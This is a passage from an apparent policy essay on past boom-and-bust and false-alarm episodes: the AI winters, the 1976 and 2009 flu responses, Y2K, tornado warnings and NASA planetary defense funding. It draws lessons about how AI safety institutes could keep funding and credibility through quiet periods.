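| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984–88 | 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it from industry |

AI received only part of this money, since the programs also covered subjects such as chips and software engineering. DARPA sold Strategic Computing to Congress by promising direct military uses, including a self-driving vehicle. In Britain, a 1982 review recommended significantly better staff and facilities for Edinburgh, and Alvey brought AI back into favor a decade after Lighthill.

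### The 1984 panel

Some researchers foresaw the downturn. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel with a worst case for the next five years. In it, Strategic Computing would collapse when its vehicles failed to drive, and the Fifth Generation would make no progress. Every startup would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would pay for AI. McDermott said some people were already calling this an "AI Winter".

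Roger Schank, also of Yale, predicted how the failure would affect public funding. He said companies were filling their AI groups with people who had only read a book on the subject. When these groups disappointed them, he expected company presidents to complain to senior officials at the Defense Department, bypassing the people at DARPA who understood research. Schank also admitted that he had overpromised. When a colleague warned him ten years earlier that he was claiming too much, he replied that he could do it all in ten years. He had not done it, and he now thought that even fifty years might be too few.

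The warning changed little, partly because most of the speakers did not quite believe it. Drew McDermott thought the worst case unlikely. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, the designer of XCON, expected disappointed customers to learn what AI could do and keep paying for it. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted that government funding would hold steady or rise. When someone in the audience asked about the canceled speech program, Ohlander blamed politics and competition from newer projects and said the chances of the same thing happening again were "nil".

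Even those who were worried had no way to slow the boom. Drew McDermott recommended self-discipline and educating the public, but nobody at the conference could make a startup or a rival laboratory lower its claims. Ohlander doubted that much could be done and told the audience, "We're pretty much riding the whirlwind." His agency had just won a large program because expectations were high, and Schank and John McDermott had companies of their own.

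### The collapse

The market for Lisp machines failed in 1987. These were expensive workstations, made by two companies from MIT, with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. By the late 1980s, cheaper general-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun could run Lisp well enough that customers had little reason to pay for a special machine.

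Expert systems lasted a little longer, but they were costly to keep up to date. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the ones it used, and few companies could afford that. Other customers found that software meant to replace experts required them to hire new ones. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, another ambitious idea that university researchers turned into products at about the same time. Those databases became standard in business, and Oracle grew rich selling them. The comparison suggests that a technology can survive early hype if it goes on to do what customers need at a price they can sustain.

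DARPA gave up on the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. *AI winter*, a much-copied chronology, dates the end of new AI spending under Strategic Computing to 1988. Federal budget cuts and a change of leadership contributed. Roland and Shiman (2002), quoted by Haigh, write in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA's leaders chose to "sweep Strategic Computing under the carpet" and turned to supercomputers for numerical work. According to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, managers had tried to reorganize the program at least eight times. The same review warns against calling the program a failure, and some of its work lasted. Speech recognition progressed well, and vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later self-driving cars.

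Japan let the Fifth Generation project run its full ten years. Its researchers built powerful parallel computers, but the machines could not hold a conversation and few people wanted to buy them. In 1992 the government gave the software away. By then the fear of Japan had faded, which removed an important reason for the American and European programs. Part of the 1980s boom was therefore itself a panic, set off by a rival's success rather than a disaster, and the money dried up when the rival no longer seemed a threat.

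The cuts did not reach everywhere. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### How research continued

Researchers changed the names of their projects, as Drew McDermott had predicted. Haigh notes that much of the work behind today's AI began in the 1980s under labels such as machine learning and pattern recognition. At the time, "artificial intelligence" meant programs that followed explicit rules, and a standard 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences. The failure of the dominant methods also helped their rivals. A summary of another Haigh column, in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, describes the field as more pluralistic after researchers lost faith in those methods.

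Universities kept paying salaries and teaching AI. In 1991, early in the winter, ACM and its partner society recommended AI and robotics as one of ten subjects that all computer science students should study, though for only nine hours of lectures. A professor with a permanent job and an ordinary workstation could keep working with few grants.

Commercial and government customers supported other work. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Waltz lists systems that detected credit card fraud and telephone services that understood speech, and credits them to three decades of sustained federal support. Public funding fell but never stopped. Machine translation survived ALPAC partly through Systran, a program that the US Air Force and later the European Commission used. Lam found its translations of official documents good enough to be useful, although it once translated "satellite channel" into French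 as if it meant the English Channel.

Speech recognition researchers regained DARPA funding in the 1980s by agreeing to regular tests. The agency had competing teams run their systems on the same recordings, and a government standards laboratory compared their error rates. Managers could then show steady progress without promising a machine that understood everything. During the funding gap, IBM and other companies had continued working on statistical methods, which did better than hand-written rules.

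Neural network research needed longer-term support. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports small international groups of scientists, had helped bring Geoffrey Hinton to the University of Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it started a program on neural computation led by Hinton, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun among its members. The program cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year, whereas Strategic Computing had averaged about $100 million a year. It mostly paid for meetings and the members' time, which kept together a group whose papers other AI researchers often rejected.

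In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image recognition contest with a neural network whose error rate was about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the nearest rival. Google soon paid about $44 million for the company the three had formed. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

CIFAR's members also had university salaries and other grants, and the winning network depended on graphics chips developed for video games and a collection of more than a million labeled images. People remember CIFAR partly because the research it supported succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of small, long-term programs that supported bad ideas. Still, CIFAR's example shows that a modest sum can sustain a research community if universities are already covering most of the costs.

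### The cost of overpromising

A few researchers' claims hurt many others who had not made them. ALPAC's verdict on machine translation threatened linguists studying grammar, and Lighthill's doubts about robots hurt AI as a whole. Senator observes in *Implications for AI Research* that commercial potential drives AI booms, but the busts also reduce research funding. At the 1984 panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State predicted that people would blame AI for the failures of companies that had applied it badly.

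Researchers exaggerated, and so did others. The National Research Council found that researchers' "bold visions" grew into excessive claims as they reached the public. But sponsors also rewarded the visions themselves, because AI had few products to sell in its early decades and relied on persuading a handful of officials that great success was close.

A made-up example shows why warnings like those of 1984 do not stop this. Suppose 20 laboratories split $200 million equally from one sponsor. An exaggerated promise wins a laboratory an extra $1 million but adds one percentage point to the chance that the sponsor cancels all the funding. The expected loss is $2 million across all 20 laboratories, but the one that exaggerated bears only $100,000 of it and comes out $900,000 ahead. If all 20 exaggerate, each gains $1 million but faces an expected loss of $2 million. Every laboratory would be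 better off if none exaggerated, yet each does better by exaggerating, no matter what the others do.

Regular public tests reduce the temptation, because a sponsor can compare a claim with a score. AI safety institutes are well placed to publish such tests, and they could protect their own reputations by promising only what they can measure. They would still be vulnerable to other people's promises. A minister who felt misled by AI companies might lose interest in everything with AI in its name, including the office that had tested the companies' claims. (Failed warnings of danger may do a different kind of damage from failed promises of benefits.)

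### What carries over to public safety bodies

The winters suggest that scattered expertise survives better than a single large office. AI research lasted because researchers had several possible employers and could describe their work in several ways. AI safety specialists could similarly move into computer security or testing other software, and their published methods would remain available. A government that later wanted to re-establish an institute would have people to hire, as Britain did when the Alvey programme began.

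But an institute needs two things that a professor with a workstation did not: access to models that companies keep secret, and enough computing power to test them. Renaming a project provides neither. An institute also could not easily rely on commercial customers for funding, since the companies with the most reason to pay for its tests would be the ones it was supposed to judge.

An AI safety institute's tests would go out of date as companies put existing systems to new uses, much as XCON's rules did whenever DEC changed its products. CIFAR could support neural network research with a few meetings a year because the work was not urgent. An institute that might have to examine a dangerous system at short notice needs a permanent staff, and in the AI winters the groups with large permanent costs and a single sponsor were the most vulnerable to cuts.

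## Whether failed warnings discredit those who gave them

Overpromising cost AI researchers money. Leicht expects people who warned of AI's dangers to lose influence if AI progress plateaus, because some of their forecasts would look wrong. Health officials faced this problem when they prepared for an influenza pandemic in 1976 that never came and one in 2009 that was milder than they had feared.

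### The swine flu affair of 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began falling ill, and one died. The CDC identified swine flu, the type of virus that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Up to 500 recruits had apparently caught it from one another, but by March nobody had found a similar outbreak anywhere else.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg 1978), written at the request of the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, reconstructs what followed. On March 10 the CDC's vaccine advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most later recalled privately putting the chance between 2 and 20 percent, but none gave a figure at the meeting. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, wanted to wait for more evidence before injecting anyone, but he spoke so mildly that other members hardly remembered what he said.

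David Sencer, the CDC's director, recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population and giving it to everyone. Only production was urgent, because manufacturers had to order eggs to grow the vaccine in, but Sencer presented production and vaccination as one decision. President Ford announced the program that month, and Congress provided $135 million.

As months passed without another outbreak, most specialists privately lowered their estimates of the chance of a pandemic. In July Ford asked whether anything had changed. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, replied that a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability "unknown". Neustadt and Fineberg point out that an unknown probability cannot fall, so Cooper's answer gave Ford no reason to reconsider.

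If officials had stated the chance of a pandemic as a number, they could have lowered it as evidence came in. Suppose they had put it at 10 percent in March and judged that a real pandemic would have a 70 percent chance of causing a second outbreak by July. When no second outbreak appeared, the chance would have dropped to (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9), or about 3 percent. Ford might still have kept the vaccine in storage, but the case for vaccinating everyone would have been much weaker.

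Vaccinations began on October 1. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart disease died soon after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended vaccination. CDC staff had expected some coincidental deaths but had not prepared the public for them. Then doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, in vaccinated people. The government stopped the program on December 16, after vaccinating more than 40 million people. Early data suggested that about one vaccinated person in 105,000 developed the syndrome, 11 times the usual rate, and that one in two million died of it. At those rates, there would have been about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

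### What the false alarm cost

Sencer and Cooper both lost their posts in early 1977. Cooper might have gone anyway because a new president had taken office, and Sencer had run the CDC for more than ten years. Califano chose Sencer's assistant director, William Foege, to replace him, which suggests that the new administration had not lost faith in the whole agency. Losing the post did not end Sencer's career in public health. In *Swine-Origin Influenza*, Sencer recalls also being involved in the American response to the 2009 pandemic.

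Neustadt and Fineberg expected the CDC to suffer more. In *Reflections*, the study's last chapter, they quote a television reporter who called the CDC almost the last federal agency journalists still considered above suspicion. They predicted that people would accuse the agency of crying wolf when it next proposed something new. But they thought the effect on the general public had been small, though they admitted that nobody had good information. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes the opposite view, that the affair set off "an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination".

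Officials kept working on influenza after the failed warning. Califano opened meetings about vaccines to the press and the public, and brought in scientists from outside the usual circle of flu experts. When a mild strain called Russian flu reached the United States in early 1978, officials proposed paying states to vaccinate people at high risk of dying, at a first-year cost of $15 million. Flu specialists had long wanted a permanent federal program, and the failed warning had helped make one a realistic prospect.

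Sencer continued to defend the decision. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), he and Millar argue that if people might die, officials should risk doing too much rather than too little. They accept that starting vaccinations on the evidence from Fort Dix is open to serious question. They also think Ford's personal involvement made the program look political and made it harder to stop.

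### The pandemic of 2009

Another new swine flu virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, and the WHO declared a pandemic on June 11. The declaration put several European governments' vaccine contracts into effect. Most patients recovered without hospital treatment, and many countries ended up with large stocks of unused vaccine.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of national parliamentarians, investigated the response to H1N1 after a member tabled a motion entitled "Faked pandemics". In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) told the Assembly that the WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger and that governments had wasted large sums. The WHO's website had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", but in May 2009, weeks before declaring H1N1 a pandemic, the WHO changed the text to say that pandemics could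 be mild or severe. It also refused to name the experts on its emergency committee, so Flynn could not check whether they had ties to drug companies. The Assembly backed the criticisms by 60 votes to one, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WHO flu misconduct debate polarising as independent review advances* (2010).

The WHO had meanwhile appointed a review committee chaired by Fineberg. Its report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), found no evidence of malfeasance or commercial influence. The committee concluded that the WHO had delayed declaring a pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. It also argued that critics should judge the warnings only by what people knew at the time. Of 899 hospital patients in one early study in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died.

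But the committee found that the WHO had brought some of the suspicion on itself. It had changed its description of a pandemic without explanation, kept its advisers' names secret and been slow to deal with their possible conflicts of interest. It also had no consistent way to describe the pandemic's severity. Its alert levels measured how far the virus had spread, so the alert could reach the highest level while most patients had only a mild illness.

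Some of the forecasts were too high, though the pandemic was a real disaster. In August 2009, American presidential advisers described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States, and the middle of that range was about five times the later estimate of actual deaths. But 87 percent of the Americans who died were under 65, whereas ordinary influenza mostly kills older people. In 2012 Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated that the virus had killed about 284,000 people worldwide in its first year, roughly 15 times the number laboratories had confirmed.

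### Trust and vaccination after 2009

*Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) surveyed the same 602 people in Switzerland in spring 2009 and again a year later. Trust in seven of the eight institutions it covered fell. The WHO had one of the largest drops but remained one of the most trusted.

Vaccination rates were low in many places. *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries* (Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues, 2012) found that 41 percent of American adults had received the pandemic vaccine by the middle of that winter, but only 11 to 13 percent had in France, Germany, Mexico and China. The official criticism of the WHO came later, so it cannot explain the low rates. According to *Pandemic Public Health Paradox*, at least 60 percent of people surveyed in Spain, Germany and Denmark in November 2009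 already thought they were unlikely to get the vaccine. *Influenza vaccination coverage against seasonal and pandemic influenza and their determinants* suggests that the French government's use of special vaccination centers instead of family doctors may also have kept people away.

The damage in France spread to ordinary flu vaccination. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* (Verger, Fressard and colleagues, 2018) used pharmacy records to follow older people and people with chronic diseases over ten winters. Vaccination had been rising in every group before the pandemic, but in the winter after it the rate fell by 12 to 25 percent in all groups except people with liver disease. In groups unaffected by later changes in official advice, the rate had not recovered by 2015–16. Verger and colleagues call this a prolonged crisis of confidence. Yet when the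 health insurance system began sending vouchers for free vaccine to people with coronary heart disease, their vaccination rate rose by 40 percent in one season. Many people who had stopped getting vaccinated, or had never started, were evidently still willing if it was easy.

Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, won a second term in 2012. But the organization's budget for outbreaks and emergencies fell by about half between 2012–13 and 2014–15, mainly because money was tight and donors had other priorities. In 2014, the WHO took more than four months to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa. Some observers suspected that it hesitated because it had been accused of exaggerating the 2009 flu pandemic. If so, a failed warning can make officials slower to give the next one, even when they keep their jobs.

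### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Specialists warned that banks, power stations and phone networks could fail at midnight on December 31, 1999. The consulting firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and the US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion.

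Very little went wrong. In one of the more serious faults, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave about 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. Many people concluded that the problem had been a hoax. But the New Year would have been quiet whether the repairs had succeeded or the danger had been small all along.

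Italy, Russia and South Korea started preparing for Y2K late and spent far less than the United States, but they also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money spent on Y2K had been wasted, and that many organizations could simply have fixed faults as they appeared. The comparison between countries is imperfect because some of the late starters relied less on old software, and they could use repairs that manufacturers had already developed for American customers. The evidence suggests that the world overspent on minor systems, but not that a large bank could safely have done nothing.

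Better evidence comes from the tests programmers ran before 2000, when they set clocks forward and watched systems fail. An AI safety institute could similarly protect its reputation by publishing the flaws that it found and that companies fixed before release. Without such a record, it could point only to the absence of disasters. But the false-alarm story did not ruin everyone involved in the repairs. John Koskinen, who had coordinated the American effort, later ran the Internal Revenue Service.

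### How strong is the cry wolf effect?

Tornado warnings provide better statistics because there are so many, and about three quarters of American ones are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They found more deaths and injuries where a larger share of recent warnings had been false, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. They did not conclude that forecasters should warn less often, because the lives saved by fewer false alarms would be lost in tornadoes that struck without warning.

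Surveys of how people respond to false alarms have had mixed results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, although their impressions of the false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people said they took protective action.

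Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) tested the effect in an experiment. Volunteers decided each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. They received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how often that advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling people the probability of frost improved their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

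People can learn from long experience how reliable tornado warnings are. Warnings of an AI catastrophe are much rarer, so politicians may judge them all by one or two famous failures. They may even judge an AI safety institute's warnings by failed forecasts from people who had nothing to do with it.

### Warnings that survive a quiet year

If officials rightly prepare for a terrible event whenever its chance reaches 10 percent, as many as nine in ten of their alarms will be false. They can limit the damage to their reputations by saying so at the start.

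In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that experts put numbers on their judgments, partly because two people who give different numbers then have to explain why. They also recommend that officials list the assumptions behind a decision and make the most expensive step depend on a clear trigger. In 1976, the trigger for vaccinating everyone could have been a second outbreak of a certain size. Congress's auditors wanted fixed points for re-evaluating a program. If experts refuse to give numbers, Neustadt and Fineberg suggest asking them what evidence would make them change course, a question later named after Alexander.

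A warning about AI could follow the same rules. Suppose an AI safety institute is forecasting whether AI systems will be able to run a leading laboratory's research without people by the end of 2028. It puts the chance at 30 percent if METR's time horizon keeps doubling at least every six months, and at 5 percent if it does not. It also thinks the trend has a 70 percent chance of continuing, so its overall estimate is 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 5, or 22.5 percent. The institute could publish all these figures and promise to review them every six months. If the doubling then slowed to less than once every six months, the estimate would drop to 5 percent under a rule published in advance. The institute would still have to track its accuracy over many forecasts, since anyone can add enough conditions to a warning to avoid ever being wrong.

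Many officials fear that such careful warnings would move no one. Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to put a number on the risk, because they thought laypeople would misunderstand it. Alexander's caution had no effect, and Lam's research committees were grateful for anyone with a strong opinion. Congress protected the vaccine's makers from lawsuits only after a mysterious illness had killed people at a veterans' convention in Philadelphia, even though laboratory tests had ruled out swine flu before the vote. Good communication may not be enough either. In *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, Gerwin (2012) found that Americans' views of the 2009 vaccine differed from the government's message, even though the government had paid careful attention to the lessons of 1976.

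The road-salting experiment is some evidence against this fear, though its volunteers were not politicians facing election. Officials can also firmly recommend a response to a danger they are unsure about. Sencer could have urged Ford to order the vaccine at once while telling him that the pandemic would probably not come.

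## How planetary defense was funded without a disaster

Planetary defense is the search for asteroids and comets that could hit Earth and for ways to deflect them. Specialists in the field have warned of a catastrophe since the early 1990s, and none has happened. Health officials lost trust or money after the flu warnings of 1976 and 2009, but NASA spent about 80 times as much on planetary defense in 2024 as in 2009. However, the money came late, and often for reasons that had little to do with fear of asteroids.

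### From Spaceguard to a space telescope

In 1990, a year after an asteroid passed close to Earth, Congress told NASA to study how to search for others. NASA's 1992 Spaceguard report concluded that objects more than one kilometer wide posed the greatest danger and that a thorough search could find most of them within a decade, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014). In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crash into Jupiter. Within weeks, a House committee asked NASA to catalog, within ten years, every object more than one kilometer wide whose orbit crosses Earth's.

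NASA opened an office in 1998 to find near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. Its goal was to find 90 percent of those over one kilometer wide within a decade. NASA reached the goal a few years late, and by 2014 it had found about 95 percent. It did most of this work on about $4 million a year, less than its headquarters staff spent on travel. A cheap program can evidently achieve a great deal during a long lull if nobody cancels it.

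In December 2005 Congress gave NASA a harder target of finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide by 2020. An object of that size could devastate a region. The law also made asteroid warning one of NASA's official duties, but it provided no money, and the search continued on its old budget for five years.

NASA created a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened that orbit by about half an hour. This was the first test of deflecting an asteroid. NASA is now building NEO Surveyor, a space telescope due to launch by June 2028. It will detect heat from asteroids, so it can find dark ones, including some that the Sun's glare hides from ground telescopes.

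### Four jumps in the budget

*How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) gives the yearly figures up to 2019. Most of the later figures come from NASA documents, including NASA (2022) and the *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (NASA, 2025).

| Fiscal year | Planetary defense budget (millions of dollars) | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | |
| 2010 | 5.8 | |
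| 2011 | 7.8 | |
| 2012 | 20.4 | Jump: search for asteroids that astronauts could visit |
| 2013 | 20.5 | |
| 2014 | 40.5 | Jump: plan to move an asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2015 | 40.0 | |
| 2016 | 50.0 | Early work on DART |
| 2017 | 60.0 | |
| 2018 | 76.0 | |
| 2019 | 157.0 | Jump: construction of DART |
| 2020 | 160.0 (House proposal) | |
| 2021 | 150.0 (projection from 2019) | |
| 2022 | 166.0 | |
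| 2023 | 135.5 | NEO Surveyor gets about half of what it needs |
| 2024 | 296.7 | Jump: construction of NEO Surveyor |
| 2025 | No total published in the request | |
| 2026 | 304.2 (request) | Congress gives NEO Surveyor alone 300.0 |
| 2027 | 346.3 (projection from 2025) | |
| 2028 | 81.0 (projection from 2025) | NEO Surveyor finished |

The inspector general reports that the budget first jumped in 2011, to about $20 million, which is close to what NASA had requested.

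Dreier, who works for a group that campaigns for planetary defense, traces the first two jumps to NASA's plans for astronauts. In 2010 the Obama administration canceled a program to return people to the Moon and decided to send them to an asteroid instead, so NASA needed to know which asteroids they could reach. For 2014 NASA proposed moving a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore, which required finding a suitable one. A National Research Council report had already explained in 2010 what a bigger search budget would achieve. The proposal for more funding was therefore ready when a policy window opened, as Kingdon recommends, but the window opened because NASA's plans changed, not because of a disaster.

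DART had a different source of support. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland was finishing a spacecraft to study the Sun and had no other planetary mission of its own to build. Congress began paying for DART in 2017, two years before NASA's budget request listed it as a formal mission. Dreier infers from the timing that legislators wanted to keep the laboratory busy. Congress also gave planetary defense $10 million more than NASA asked for in 2017 and $26 million more in 2018, which is consistent with that motive but doesn't prove it.

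### Did the money follow the scares?

The comet impacts on Jupiter quickly prompted a request from Congress, but NASA took four years to open its search office and then spent only about $4 million a year on it. The impacts probably helped set the goal but brought little money.

The Chelyabinsk explosion probably did not cause the doubling of NASA's asteroid search budget the following year. In February 2013, an asteroid 18 meters wide exploded over the Russian city and injured more than 1,000 people, mostly with broken glass. But Dreier points out that the White House had already decided on the increase before the explosion. Congress still had to approve it afterwards, but it had given NASA exactly what it requested for the search in 2012 and 2013, so it would probably have approved the 2014 request without the explosion.

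The asteroid 2024 YR4 caused a scare in early 2025. In January astronomers calculated that its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 had passed 1 percent, the level at which a 2017 policy required NASA to alert the rest of the government. More observations in February lowered the estimate almost to zero. Because NASA had fixed the threshold in advance and published the odds as they changed, it could withdraw the warning without having to admit a mistake.

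Three months later the Trump administration requested $304.2 million for planetary defense in 2026, only 2.5 percent more than in 2024, and proposed cutting funding for ground-based searches from $41.0 million to $38.0 million. Planetary defense still did well compared with the rest of NASA's science, which faced a 47 percent cut, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* reports that Congress eventually gave the NEO Surveyor telescope $33.7 million more than the request. But the same law also saved two Venus missions that the administration wanted to cancel, and those had no connection to the asteroid scare. NASA had already built much of the telescope, which is a simpler explanation for its funding than the scare.

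These three events suggest that scares affect Congress's requests more than its spending. Public support for planetary defense has also been strong without a disaster. In a 2023 Pew survey, six in ten Americans said monitoring dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. As with other kinds of preparedness, that support did not guarantee funding.

### What each year of searching buys

Astronomers estimate how many near-Earth objects of a given size exist by searching part of the sky and counting what they find. They can then state a survey's completeness, the share of the estimated total that they have found. If none of the known objects will hit Earth in the next century, only the unknown ones can take people by surprise. The yearly chance of such a surprise is about

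r × (1 − C),

where r is the average number of impacts per year by objects of that size and C is the completeness. This assumes that the objects astronomers have not found are as likely to hit Earth as those they have.

NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency estimated an object over 140 meters wide hits Earth about every 5,000 years, and one over a kilometer wide about every million years. The results below combine these rates with the completeness figures.

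| Objects | Share found | Yearly chance of impact by an unknown object |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km, 2025 | 96% | 1 in 25 million |
| Over 140 m, before any search | 0% | 1 in 5,000 |
| Over 140 m, 2014 | 24% | 1 in 6,600 |
| Over 140 m, 2025 | 45% | 1 in 9,100 |
| Over 140 m, if NASA meets its goal | 90% | 1 in 50,000 |

The search for asteroids shows that most of them are harmless and gives people time to deflect or prepare for any that are not.

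Between September 2014 and April 2025, the share of near-Earth objects over 140 meters that had been found rose by 21 percentage points, or about two points a year. NASA spent roughly $40 million on searches in most of those years, so each point cost about $20 million and lowered the yearly chance of a surprise impact by 1 in 500,000. At that pace, NASA would reach 90 percent in the late 2040s. It expects NEO Surveyor to reach that level within 10 to 12 years of starting work, or by about 2040.

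These percentages are uncertain because the total number of objects is an estimate. In 2014 the NASA Office of Inspector General reported that the agency had found about 10 percent of the objects over 140 meters, but its later report, *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), gives 24 percent for the same month. Dreier's figure for January 2019 is 40 percent, which would mean that progress had since slowed badly or that astronomers had revised the total again.

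Sands described the problem that successful prevention leaves nothing to see. Even a rough percentage of objects found solves much of this problem, because it gives NASA progress to report. NASA can tell Congress that it knows of more than 11,000 near-Earth objects over 140 meters wide and has about 13,000 left to find.

The goal also made failure obvious, and the missed deadline became an argument for more funding. In 2020 the inspector general recommended that NASA ask for enough money to finish the survey. In 2021 a House committee acknowledged that NASA had lacked the resources to meet its target and proposed $197 million for planetary defense, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU 2021). NASA ended up with $166 million for that year. In 2022 Congress told NASA to prioritize NEO Surveyor and to report every year until it had found 90 percent of the objects. NASA's planetary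 defense strategy also promises to "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation", but the inspector general noted in 2025 that nobody could measure progress toward that. Still, the numerical goal did not bring in money by itself, since NASA's planetary defense budget was tiny in the five years after the 2005 law.

### A missed target and a delayed telescope

When the 2020 deadline passed, NASA had found less than half of the objects it was supposed to find. The gap has practical consequences. In July 2019, astronomers discovered an asteroid between 60 and 130 meters wide on the day it passed Earth, well inside the Moon's orbit.

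Poor management was part of the problem. The 2014 audit found that one official at NASA headquarters ran the search program without dedicated staff. In 2013 this official oversaw 64 grants, contracts and other awards. The same person helped choose the application reviewers, recommended the winners and judged their work. The auditors found no fraud, but they found a five-year, $6.5 million grant to a survey whose ability to detect asteroids had fallen steeply. The program had no plan with milestones or cost estimates, so its managers could not say how much money they needed. NASA used the audit to justify creating the coordination office.

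The new office had the same weakness. In May 2025, planetary defense had a budget of roughly $300 million a year, but the office had one full-time civil servant and enough part-time staff to equal about three full-time employees in total. Another NASA office drafted a study criticizing these arrangements in 2023 but never released it, because it expected resistance from the agency's leaders. In March 2025, NASA announced that it was closing the office that wrote the study.

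NEO Surveyor suffered from competition inside NASA because its main purpose is to protect people, while NASA's science division mostly values missions for what they discover. The project did not receive the money it requested in 2021, and the request for 2022 was the first to include explicit funding for it, according to Dreier (2021). For 2023, NASA had expected the telescope to need $174.2 million, but the administration asked for only $39.9 million. The National Space Society's *The Urgently Needed NEO Surveyor Spacecraft to Detect Dangerous Asteroids* describes how space advocates lobbied Congress to restore some of the missing money, and the project received $90 million.

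NASA then postponed the launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the telescope's estimated cost from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The inspector general blamed unstable funding. NASA had spent $84 million less than planned on the project in 2023, although that cut was not the only cause of the roughly $600 million increase. The telescope's budget has since recovered. In June 2024, NASA planned to spend $209.7 million on it, and by September had raised this to $255.7 million (NASA, 2024). The administration's 2027 budget request kept funding for NEO Surveyor but cut research grants, according to The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. AGU (2026) reported that a congressional committee proposed $283.7 million for the telescope in May 2026.

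The budget is due to fall from $346.3 million to $81.0 million in 2028 because a finished telescope costs much less than one under construction, so the fall is not in itself neglect. But NASA has not budgeted for another planetary defense mission after the telescope. Most of the growth since 2014 paid for spacecraft, and little of it went to the staff and telescopes that NASA uses every night. The budget for routine searches was about $41 million in both 2014 and 2025, so inflation had reduced its value by about a quarter. One observatory told the inspector general that it needed to replace two old cameras. The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* describes the program's hold on its money as "tenuous", even after the increases.

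### Which advantages AI safety could copy

Nobody seriously disputes that a large asteroid impact would be a disaster, and astronomers can estimate how often one happens. The danger also stays the same during a lull, so NASA has never had to answer the argument that asteroids have become less dangerous. An AI safety institute would face that argument about AI during a slowdown. It also has no equivalent of the impact rate, so it could not calculate how much another test reduces the risk.

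An AI testing institute could publish its completeness, meaning the share of highly capable models it tested before release. If companies released 20 such models in a year and the institute had tested nine, its completeness would be 45 percent, and legislators could see what a larger budget would add. The comparison with asteroids is imperfect. An asteroid's orbit changes little, so once astronomers have tracked it, they can usually rule out an impact for decades, but companies constantly release and modify models. The institute would therefore need steady funding just to stay at 45 percent, and it could still miss a danger in a model it had tested.

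Planetary defense's lack of opponents is harder to copy. It mostly competes with other scientific projects for funding, and asteroids have no owners to object, whereas AI companies would lose money if an institute's findings delayed a product. But DART shows that a safety program can gain supporters who want the work itself. An institute that contracted work to universities, government laboratories and independent testing firms would give them a reason to defend its budget, particularly if a slump left them with little other work.

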